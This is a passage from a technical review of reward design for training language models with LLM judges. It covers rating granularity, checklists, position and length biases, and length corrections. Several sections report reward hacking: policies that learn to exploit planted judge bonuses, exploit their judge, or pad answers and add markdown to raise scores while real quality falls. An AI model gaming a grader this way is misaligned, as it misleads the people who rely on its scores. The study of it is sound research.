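| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0 ± 0.6 → 13.9 ± 0.7 | 26.6 ± 0.4 → 25.5 ± 1.4 | 37.1 ± 2.1 → 40.0 ± 7.1 | 30.2 ± 0.3 → 33.3 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 15.8 ± 1.4 → 16.4 ± 0.3 | 28.0 ± 0.5 → 28.5 ± 0.6 | 38.3 ± 0.5 → 40.2 ± 2.8 | 33.4 ± 0.6 → 34.9 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 ± 0.5 → 25.2 ± 0.8 | 31.3 ± 0.8 → 31.5 ± 0.4 | 55.8 ± 0.6 → 55.5 ± 1.3 | 51.6 ± 0.5 → 50.5 ± 0.2 |
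| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1 ± 0.4 → 26.9 ± 0.3 | 32.1 ± 0.4 → 32.6 ± 0.5 | 55.7 ± 0.7 → 58.9 ± 1.4 | 52.2 ± 0.7 → 52.0 ± 1.1 |

Ratings had the higher mean in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. The gains were small, averaging 1.1 points with GPT-OSS-20B and about a third of a point with Qwen2.5-3B. Only five of the 16 differences exceed both standard deviations, and four of those favour ratings. The 16 comparisons come from only eight pairs of training setups, each evaluated on two test sets. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, ratings scored 0.4 to 2.4 points higher on three test sets and 1.0 point lower on the fourth.

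The two versions differed in where they placed the explanation as well as in the number of levels. The true/false prompt puts the explanation before the verdict, while the rating prompt lists the score first. This order seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues compared three true/false prompts, the one that put the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 cases.

Those verdict-first policies are a fairer baseline for the ratings, and against them the result depends almost entirely on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings still win seven of eight comparisons, with an average lead of about 1 point. With Qwen2.5-3B, they lose all eight, by 1.5 points on average. A finer scale may therefore help only if the judge is good enough to use it. (GPT-OSS-20B also comes from the same family as the model that graded the policies. If the two share tastes, finer ratings may pass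 on more of them.)

### More ties, equally good policies

The obvious explanation for the gains is that ratings break ties. Ratings lowered the share of tied pairs within a group in all eight settings and the share of completely tied groups in seven.

But the true/false rewards were not very coarse. The lists average about seven criteria, and seven equally weighted verdicts allow eight different totals (rating each criterion from 0 to 10 would allow 71). With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs tied, and only 3% to 8% of groups tied completely. A scale with 2.6 to 3.8 equally used levels would produce about as many tied pairs, and the rate is similar to that of the 1 to 5 scale in the experiment of Gondara and colleagues.

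One of the study's own results also counts against this account. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true/false verdicts without explaining them, the share of tied pairs for Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions rose from 35% to 69%, and the share of completely tied groups rose from 6% to 39%. Yet the policy scored 26.2% on HealthBench and 32.3% on RaR-Medicine, compared with 26.1% and 32.1% when the judge explained its verdicts. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run, so the other runs may have had fewer ties. Still, the policy apparently lost over a third of its training groups without scoring any lower.

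Partial credit may explain the gains better. Under the true/false prompt, an answer fails a criterion if it misses any part of the criterion. An answer that uses the patient's weight and two of the three blood values gets the same verdict as one that ignores all four. With a rating, the first answer can score higher, so training can reward partial improvements before the policy can meet the whole criterion.

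Accuracy explains the gains even less well. Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models. Switching to ratings made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four settings, although its ratings trained better policies. The same switch made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of four settings, but the policies benefited little.

However, the study measured accuracy differently for the two formats. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating of 7 scores 0.9 if the stronger models' average rating is 8. A judge that is always one point off therefore never reaches full accuracy, even if it ranks every answer correctly. This may partly explain why the more useful judge was not always the more accurate one.

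### Adding or removing a middle grade

Developers disagree about whether adding even a third grade helps. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that writes research reports and a judge that gives one of three verdicts on each criterion. Before training, the developers merge the three verdicts into two, in a way that depends on the type of criterion. They report that this removes noise from the middle category and makes training converge faster.

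Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends keeping at least three grades. Suppose a judge passes answers whose underlying score is above 6. The verdicts stay the same if training moves a weak answer from 2 to 5, or if all the scores move towards 6 or away from it without crossing it. A third grade adds a second cutoff, so the same changes alter some of the grades.

Cole tested whether coarse grades reveal a change in scoring by using a judge with seven criteria on maths and science problems and stretching the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. Pass/fail verdicts never revealed the change. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test given both score distributions detected it at least 96.5% of the time. The experiment measured what a developer could notice during training, not whether three grades train a better policy. Cole also proves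 that no number of grades can expose a style that raises every criterion in the same proportions as a real improvement would.

A developer can also get a finer reward without asking the judge for finer verdicts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate verdicts but weights each one by how well it distinguishes the policy's current answers. Two answers that meet different criteria can then get different rewards even if their fixed points add up to the same total. The method scored 1.7 points above GRPO across four test sets, a gain at least as large as the one from GPT-OSS-20B's ratings.

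### One overall rating against a checklist

Giving the judge a list of criteria can make more difference than the length of the rating scale. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on single ratings from 1 to 10, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The policy scored 23.9% on a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench when the judge saw only the prompt and the answer, and 35.9% when the judge also saw a list of criteria for that prompt.

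Part of that 12-point gain comes from the reference answers shown to the model that wrote the lists. Lists written without reference answers gave 32.0%, and a judge with the reference answer but no list gave 31.7%.

The gain was also much smaller in a comparison on synthetic medical data with four different judges, where the lists added between 0.1 and 4.7 points. HealthBench grades answers against lists of criteria, which may favour policies trained with such lists. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader in the main tests.

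Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up weighted yes/no checks instead of asking for one rating. This can produce a finer reward. With their weights, two essential, three important and two optional criteria can add up to 24 different totals. But the single rating from 1 to 10 did better overall, despite having fewer possible values.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives a stronger example of a fine scale failing. Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each answer 25 ratings from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged them. In one version the judge rated the answer as a whole, and in another it rated the answer on each item of a checklist written for the prompt. A third used UltraFeedback's method of rating four general aspects from 1 to 5. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation.

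| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| One overall rating, 0 to 100, averaged | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Four aspects, 1 to 5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Checklist, 0 to 100 per item, averaged | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The overall rating had a much finer scale than the 1 to 5 ratings, but the policy trained on it did worse than the starting model on all four benchmarks. The policy trained on 1 to 5 ratings of four aspects did better than the one trained on the overall rating on three of the four.

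The checklist version had other advantages. Programs checked some of the requirements, and the researchers kept the pairs with the largest gaps on any single item. On a fifth benchmark, FollowBench, a checklist policy trained without the programs still met all the constraints 73.8% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the policy trained on overall ratings.

A fine scale can fail to separate a good answer from a bad one. On one prompt, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one answer was correct while the other was a jumble of several languages. Without the checklist, the judge's averaged rating was 100 for both. With the checklist, which gave it a specific question to answer, the judge rated the translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

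Han and colleagues address the same weakness by training their reward model on each problem's reference reasoning and damaged versions of it. The reward model therefore learns to tell apart answers to the same prompt, which GRPO requires.

### One rating or many

Averaging repeated ratings also gives a finer score and reduces random error. If the errors are independent, averaging three ratings reduces the random error to 58% of that of a single rating, and averaging 25 reduces it to 20%.

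The checklist researchers trained policies on averages of 3, 5, 10 or 25 ratings. On IFEval and InFoBench, the number of ratings made little difference. On FollowBench, using fewer than 25 gave less consistent gains, and the clearest losses were on constraints about content or situation. On eight GPUs, grading took 32 hours with three ratings and 92 hours with 25.

They did not train on single ratings, the comparison most developers would want. The closest evidence is from Patel and colleagues, whose MaxRL baseline gained only 1.4 points of win rate from using the most common of 16 ratings instead of a single one. That gain required sixteen times as many calls and is within the benchmark's error.

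### When the training judge's score keeps rising

All these results depend on when training stopped and who graded the policy. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by using gpt-oss-120b's ratings as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its ratings from 0 to 9, trained policies on the smaller judges' ratings, and scored the policies with gpt-oss-120b during training. They used expected ratings as rewards because these separate answers better than whole numbers do.

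When judges rated without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum rating of 9 from the judge that trained them. By gpt-oss-120b's ratings, all the policies ended up exploiting their judge, whatever its size. With larger judges, gpt-oss-120b's ratings peaked higher and began to fall later. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a checklist for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b, raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.88 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge.

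Agreement with the larger judge was a poor guide to what would happen in training. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning reached an alpha of 0.86, as did an 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Policies trained with the first kept gaining by gpt-oss-120b's ratings, while policies trained with the second exploited their judge. (Even the gains were misleading, because the Llama policy had found answers that fool gpt-oss-120b as well.)

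Liu and colleagues trained no policies on whole-number ratings for comparison, so their results don't show whether finer scores speed up or slow down the decline. Finer scores did not prevent the decline, however. If the study had stopped at the peak, it would have reported an improvement.

### Why the results differ

Finer ratings could still help, even though Gondara and colleagues detected no benefit when they trained policies on selected data. Their experiment would probably have missed gains as small as those with GPT-OSS-20B, which were about 1 point on a different measure. They also trained their policies only to imitate the selected answers, which requires less of a judge than GRPO does.

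Viswanathan and colleagues got gains from coarse levels, starting with reward models whose scores almost never tie and merging those scores into groups. Zhang, Li and colleagues started with rewards that tied on about a third of pairs and made them finer. These results look harder to reconcile, but both changes could help if the best number of levels lies somewhere in between.

The value of extra rating levels probably also depends on what they record. When a judge rates a single criterion, they mostly show how fully an answer meets it, but in an overall score they can also reflect hedging, tone or anything else the judge likes. This would explain why ratings helped with a strong judge and specific criteria, while averaged overall ratings from a 72-billion-parameter judge made a policy worse.

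A finer score could also train a better policy in a short run but a worse one in a long run, because policies need time to find a judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, while Gunjal and colleagues stopped at 300. The calculation applied to the ratings matters too. Patel and colleagues gained about a point on some tests by treating the same ratings as ordered steps.

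### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would vary only the number of rating levels and keep the judge, initial policy, prompts and compute budget the same. The judge would score each answer once, with an expected rating on a fine scale. Researchers would then train the policy separately on the unrounded scores and on the same scores rounded to two, three, five and ten levels. They would round the scores because asking the judge to use five different scales would also change its judgments.

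The researchers would have to fix the boundaries between levels before training, for example by dividing the reference policy's answers equally among the levels. They would also have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn a tiny lead in reward into the largest possible advantage, and start every version with the same average spread of rewards. Otherwise, one version might do better just because its updates were larger.

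Repeated runs would be essential. In most of the settings Zhang, Li and colleagues tested, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 1.4 points. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the experiment would need about ten runs per version, or fifty in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. That many runs is feasible with small policies.

People would compare answers from two versions without knowing which was which. Detecting a win rate of 53% would take about 2,200 comparisons. The graders should compare policies from early, middle and late in training, because the two camps predict different changes over time. If finer scores mainly add information about quality, the policies trained on them should stay ahead. If finer scores mainly add the judge's quirks, the policy trained on unrounded scores should lead early, if at all, and then fall behind those trained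 on coarser scores, even as its judge's ratings keep rising. A second set of runs with a weaker judge would test whether the benefit of finer ratings depends on the judge as strongly as the results with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen2.5-3B suggest.

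## Do position and length biases reach the policy?

A judge's bias can reach the policy only through features of the answers that the policy controls, such as their length. The policy doesn't control whether the judge reads an answer first or second.

The KL-penalised optimum depends only on each answer's mean rating. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points to the answer shown first and takes 0.3 points off the other. If the developer picks the order at random, each answer gains as often as it loses, so its mean rating stays the same and the bias only adds noise. If the judge instead adds 0.2 points to every long answer, the mean ratings of long answers rise. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by exp(0.2/0.5), or about 1.5.

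Position bias does more harm when an answer's position is correlated with its source. If a developer always shows the new policy's answer first and the previous policy's answer second, a judge that favours the first slot will give the new policy undeserved wins. Training on those verdicts then reinforces whatever distinguishes the new answers, including faults.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to the reward to see how a policy would respond. One judge scored answers normally, and a second checked for a feature such as certain words, self-praise, a blessing or a rigid format. Answers with the feature got a bonus of 0.5, on a scale where a score above 0.5 counted as success. Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on two datasets, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after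 68 to 478 steps. It never did so in the other two, perhaps because the feature was too rare in its answers.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already correlated with answer quality early in training. Wang and colleagues didn't plant a bonus for length, but length varies in almost every group of samples and often correlates with quality, so a policy should learn to exploit such a bonus quickly.

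### Which answer comes first

Gondara and colleagues measured slot bias by having each of their three judges compare 500 answers with a fixed opponent in both orders. Verdicts ran from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for the candidate over the opponent and b is its preference for the first slot, then

verdict with the candidate first = q + b

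verdict with the candidate second = −q + b

Half the sum of the two verdicts gives b, and half the difference gives q. The average b was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano, which strongly favoured the first. A correction tuned on one judge could therefore worsen another's position bias.

The judges also compared an answer with itself 4,000 times. Nemotron called a tie only 42.3% of the time and otherwise mostly chose the first slot. DeepSeek called a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen 99.6%, so a test with identical answers would not have detected that both favour one slot when the answers differ.

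This may be why Soumik (2026), testing five well-known judges with identical answers in *Judging the Judges*, found position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 and called it negligible. But when Anand had judges compare different systems, going first gave an advantage of 8.6 points, 1.23 times the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons. In the spoken dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first answer by 4.7%, while people slightly favoured the second.

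In the experiment by Gondara and colleagues, slot bias influenced the choice of training data. Their tournament compared answers in the order the dataset listed them, so the first-listed answer always appeared in the first slot and the last-listed answer always appeared in the second. On prompts with four answers, DeepSeek picked the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time and Nemotron picked the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would be 25%.

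Listing order was almost uncorrelated with quality (a rank correlation of 0.05), so the bias mostly replaced good picks with arbitrary ones. Models trained on DeepSeek's picks still beat models trained on random answers according to three of the four evaluating judges. The result would have been worse if one model's answers had always come first, because training on Nemotron's picks would then have taught the policy to imitate that model.

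### Balancing the slots and averaging over both orders

In group-relative training, all the answers come from the same policy, so their listing order is effectively random and slot bias mainly adds noise. The amount of noise depends on the comparison schedule. Suppose a judge compares every pair among eight answers, and each answer's score is its average verdict over its seven comparisons. The table shows the error that slot bias adds to this average for the two sizes of bias above.

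| Schedule | Comparisons | Error when b is 0.33 | Error when b is 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing order | 28 | up to 0.33 | up to 0.89 |
| Random slots | 28 | typically 0.12 | typically 0.34 |
| Balanced slots (first in three or four of seven) | 28 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Both orders | 56 | 0 | 0 |

Balancing the slots removes six-sevenths of the largest error without extra calls to the judge. Comparing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the rest but doubles the number of calls.

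Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a preference for a feature of the answer itself, such as length, because the longer answer is longer in either position. It also can't improve a judge's ability to tell which answer is better. After Gondara and colleagues removed the position effect, Nemotron's preferences correlated at only 0.10 with the gaps in GPT-4's ratings, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek's.

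The correction is also incomplete near the ends of the verdict scale. If a judge prefers an answer by 1 point and adds 1.5 points for the first slot, its verdicts in the two orders should be 2.5 and 0.5. But verdicts can't exceed 2, so the estimated preference shrinks from 1 to 0.75.

Some developers instead keep the winner if both orders agree and call a tie otherwise. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 points. With a strongly biased judge, however, it turns most close pairs into ties.

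When the opponent is fixed and always in the second slot, every candidate gets the same b, and subtracting the group mean cancels it. But a strong bias towards the first slot pushes verdicts to the top of the scale, where they tie. This may be one reason why 67% of prompts had a tie for first place with Nemotron in this format, compared with 23% with DeepSeek.

### The order of score options and criteria

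A judge that rates one answer at a time could still have a position bias, because its prompt lists the possible ratings in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a rating from a list of described levels is a multiple-choice question. They gave six open judges the same five levels in ten orders, with each level appearing twice in each position.

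A judge that relied only on the descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 31.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B picked each of these positions close to 20% of the time.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that listing the rating levels from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's ratings and 32% to 46% of Qwen3-8B's, depending on the dataset. Each number kept its meaning, unlike in the reversed scales described earlier.

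The bias also varies with the number of levels. Xu and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the judge picks all positions equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. For most judges, V was lowest with three or five levels and higher with two or nine. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.114 with five levels to 0.220 with nine. However, the nine-level test used only two of the four datasets, and this judge was most biased on those two. On them, V works out at about 0.15 with five levels, so adding levels increased the bias less than the averages suggest.

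When a prompt asks for ratings on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the ratings. This effect was significant in 58 of 60 tests. A criterion's average rating typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 1 to 5 scale between its best and worst positions, and by 0.8 points at most.

The policy controls neither order. If the developer uses one order for all the answers to a prompt, a constant shift in their ratings cancels when the group mean is subtracted. Shuffling the order separately for each answer would be worse than keeping it fixed, because it would turn the constant shift into noise. Averaging each answer's rating over several orders avoids this if every answer gets the same orders.

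The shift may not be constant, though, because a preference for the last option changes the score most when the judge is undecided. Suppose the last option is 5 and the preference doubles its odds. An answer that the judge would split evenly between 4 and 5 gains 0.17 points on average, while an answer with a 95% chance of a 4 and a 5% chance of a 5 gains less than 0.05. A policy could then get a higher reward by writing answers that are hard to judge. This is a conjecture, since Xu and colleagues trained no policies.

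They did test how the order of the options affects the choice of the best answer. Averaging ten readings in different orders put a different answer first than averaging ten readings in one order on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias can't explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts despite having almost no preferred position. Many of the changes may be broken ties, since repeated readings in one order nearly always gave the same whole number, while averages over different orders have decimals.

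Developers don't need all ten orders, since three gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people and five gave 87%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding two worked reference points to the prompt reduced the bias by about a third.

### Do judges prefer longer answers?

A policy can always write more if that raises its ratings. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that a simple reward for length could reproduce much of the improvement that policies gained from reward models, as *Penalizing Length* (2025) recounts. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. These win rates correct the evaluation of a trained policy, but not the reward used to train it.

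More recent judges vary widely. Soumik gave five of them 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other without being better. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With so few pairs, the last two could easily be zero. All five judges usually recognised when extra length was useful, since they preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time. (These were comparisons, which can make judges more sensitive to distracting features than ratings do.)

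Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers formatted in markdown to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A policy controls both its formatting and its length, so correcting for length alone still leaves it an easy way to raise the judge's ratings by adding markdown.

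People also prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench*, the preference for longer responses was 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. If human verdicts are the standard, only the difference between these figures counts as the judges' error. Some judges show hardly any preference for longer answers. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and its rating was at most 0.15, and answers with the top rating were shorter than those one level below.

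### Answer length during training

A policy can learn to write more even if its judge has no preference for length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the points. The trained policy's answers were four times as long. Its score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The policy wrote 10,900 characters when told only that a baby had a fever, and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

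To separate length from quality, the researchers halved the limit on answer length and trained again. Answers became 42% shorter, but the physicians' score rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The score rose much more when the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but changed how the points added up. It reached 34.9 when the judge awarded points for each group of criteria on an all-or-nothing basis, and 36.7 when it gave one overall rating based on the full list.

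Under the simple sum, an answer could make up for missing the key recommendation by mentioning other items on the list. Naming one more item raised the reward of the untrained model's answers by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The policy's answers grew longer because extra content earned points, and most of the harm came from their content rather than their length.

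The best version of the method rewrote each group of criteria as a single requirement. Grading these requirements on four levels instead of pass or fail barely changed the physicians' score, from 36.8 to 36.3. Even the best version produced answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B. Their rubrics put 90.2% of the weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on things it should avoid or get right. Three strong judges that didn't see the rubrics rated answers from before and after training on a scale of 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The answers got much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational and doesn't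 show that length caused the errors.

Length doesn't always grow this much. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B for 1,000 steps on open-ended prompts with three different rewards. The model's average output grew by only 9% to 12%, from 3,792 tokens to 4,207 with a reward model, 4,125 with a judge that used a checklist and 4,248 with a judge that didn't. However, these counts include the reasoning the model writes before its answer, so the answers themselves may have grown more.

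Imitating selected answers has even less effect. The models that Gondara and colleagues trained on a judge's picks averaged 1,044 to 1,257 characters per answer, compared with 1,072 to 1,113 for models trained on random picks.

### Correcting the judge

Developers can try to remove the incentive to pad answers by changing how the judge scores them. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a judging prompt which states that lists of desirable content reward padding. The judge is told to increase the weight of criteria that forbid errors or unnecessary material, until breaking one lowers the score by at least as much as the forbidden content could raise it. The judge may not lower these weights. The reward then depends on a second judgment about each answer, which can also be wrong and can differ between answers to the same prompt.

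Another correction of this kind is to group criteria so that all the criteria in a group must be met together. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this required no change to the training algorithm, and a language model could do the grouping once, before training. Raising the KL penalty was less useful. At β = 0.04, the answers returned to nearly their original length, but the policy learned very little.

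### Correcting the reward or the loss

The simplest correction to the reward is to subtract points for every token. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's scores. The answers got shorter, but the policy became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

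Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can push the policy toward another feature that still raises the reward. They prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias or only moved it to another feature. A developer therefore has to examine answers from policies trained with the correction, and track confidence and flattery as well as length.

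*SERL* (2025) scales each win in a comparison by the loser's length divided by the winner's. If a 200-word answer beats a 300-word one, the result counts as 1.5 wins, but if the longer answer wins, it counts as only 0.67. The same formula applies to questions that need a long answer.

A length correction can also reverse the judge's ranking of two answers. Suppose the answers score 4.2 and 4.1, and the correction takes 0.2 points from the better one because it is longer. Training then favours the worse answer. Weng and colleagues tested this by applying GR³, a published method that rescales rewards by length, to stored answers. GR³ reversed the sign of 11.5% of the advantages when the reward was a judge's rating, and 18.6% when it was a checklist score. When they first reduced the same scores to two values, fewer than 1% of the advantages changed sign.

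Their own method, QGLAS, first computes the advantages from quality alone. Among the answers with positive advantages, it then gives a bonus to those that are shorter than the group's average. If their lengths are 400, 600 and 800 tokens, only the 400-token answer gets a bonus. No advantage can change sign, and the bonus is smaller when the ratings already separate these answers clearly.

The table compares the methods at roughly equal length, using quality scores from a reward model. "Gain kept" is the share of the improvement over the untrained model that remains after the correction. GRLC, from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano report, also builds length into the reward.

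| Method | Qwen3-4B, tokens | Gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash, tokens | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3,792 | – | 6,571 | – |
| No length correction | 4,207 | 100% | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 2,824 | 75.5% | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 2,877 | 74.9% | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 2,845 | 102.0% | 4,904 | 98.4% |

Sign reversals explain some of the quality lost with GR³. When Weng and colleagues set every reversed advantage to zero during training, the share of the gain that was kept rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, with almost no change in length.

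QGLAS worked about as well with a judge's ratings as the reward. The average output fell by 29%, from 4,248 to 3,016 tokens, while the average benchmark score barely changed (24.50 to 24.48). This is good evidence that training can shorten outputs without lowering their quality. However, GPT-4.1 graded two of the three benchmarks, and any bias it has toward long or short answers would affect the comparison.

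When a judge gives every answer in a group the same rating, QGLAS does nothing, because no answer has a positive advantage. A length penalty built into the reward instead breaks the tie by length alone, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies even a tiny penalty. This is a serious risk with coarse ratings. The sign-reversal test used two-valued scores but didn't detect the problem, because it left out advantages of zero.

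Direct preference optimisation allows a correction for length in the loss. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the standard loss conflates length with quality and proposed a length-aware term as a partial remedy. Such a term can attribute part of a longer answer's win to its length, so that the policy's log-ratios have to account for less of the win. Like a per-token penalty, a term that depends only on length treats padding and necessary detail the same.

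### A small length bonus on a rounded scale

A small length bonus can reach the policy even if the judge rounds its scores. Suppose a judge forms an exact score, adds 0.2 points if the answer is the longer of two, and rounds the result to a whole number. An answer worth 4.0 becomes 4.2 and still gets a 4, but an answer worth 4.4 becomes 4.6 and gets a 5 instead of a 4.

If quality is spread evenly, the 0.2-point bonus moves one answer in five past the next rounding boundary. Those answers gain a whole point and the others gain nothing, so the average bonus is still 0.2 points.

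If every answer's quality sits in the middle of a level, the bonus disappears only when the judge is consistent. Suppose an answer is worth exactly 4.0 and the judge makes a random error before rounding. The average bonus is 0.07 points when the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, 0.15 when the standard deviation is 0.3, and nearly the full 0.2 when it is 0.5.

The policy can also keep lengthening its answers. If each doubling of length adds 0.2 points, an answer that starts at 4.0 reaches the boundary at 4.5 once it is about 5.7 times as long.

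How rounding affects the trained policy depends on the method. The table shows how often the KL-penalised optimum gives the long answer across many prompts, each with a long and a short answer that are equally good and equally likely before training. Answer quality is uniformly distributed across prompts.

| β | Exact scores | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 60% |

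With rounded scores, the two answers tie on four prompts out of five, and on those prompts both remain equally likely however small β is. Rounding therefore limits how much the average length grows at this optimum. A real language model's answers would probably lengthen more, because learning to write long answers to one prompt tends to lengthen its answers to others.

When a GRPO group contains only these two answers, exact scores give the longer one an advantage of +1 every time, while rounded scores do so one time in five. Exact scores therefore push the policy towards length five times as hard on average. This difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the longer answer's average advantage is 0.1 in both cases.

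Rounding treats a real improvement of 0.2 points exactly as it treats a length bonus of that size, so these results don't by themselves support coarse scales. It hides four in five such improvements and exaggerates the fifth. A coarse scale filters out length bias only if its boundaries fall between groups of answers that differ in quality. Otherwise, it helps on balance only when most small differences in the judge's scores are bias, as people who worry about oversensitivity believe. The sign-reversal test of Weng and colleagues doesn't show whether coarse scales help, because they reduced the scores to two values before adding the length term, whereas a biased judge adds its bonus before rounding.

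The dispute is therefore about how much of a small difference in ratings comes from length. To measure this, a researcher could write two longer versions of each answer, adding the same number of words to both. One would add only padding, and the other would add something human graders consider a real improvement. The judge would give all the versions exact scores, which the researcher would then round to ten, five, three and two levels.

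Rounding would be filtering out length bias if padding earned a smaller share of the total gain on coarser scales. The calculation predicts that this share stays the same when quality is evenly spread. If it does, a coarse scale would make the signal rougher without filtering out the bias.

The training experiment proposed in the previous section could then test the effect on policies. Researchers would record the average answer length throughout training, and people would compare answers of similar length from policies trained on exact and rounded scores. A second set of runs that kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation would show whether that step does more than the number of levels to make policies learn to write longer answers.

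## How a gap between two ratings should set a gap in log-ratios

Suppose a judge rates one answer 5 and another answer to the same prompt 4. At the KL-penalised optimum, each answer's log-ratio is its rating divided by β, minus log Z(x). Both answers share the same Z(x), so subtracting one log-ratio from the other removes it:

g = d / β

The gap between the two ratings is d, and g is the log-ratio of the higher-rated answer minus that of the lower-rated one. With β = 0.5, g should be 2 when the ratings differ by one point.

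Many methods that train on pairs don't follow this straight-line link function. Each method has its own loss, and training pushes the gap g toward the value that minimizes that loss. Most of these losses use the logistic curve, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(4) is 0.98.

### Losses that use only the order

Direct preference optimisation minimises

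loss = −log σ(βg)

This loss ignores the rating gap d. It also keeps falling as g grows, so it aims at an infinite gap. A finite target exists only if the judge sometimes prefers the other answer. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, if the judge prefers the first answer with probability p, the average loss is smallest when

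βg = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

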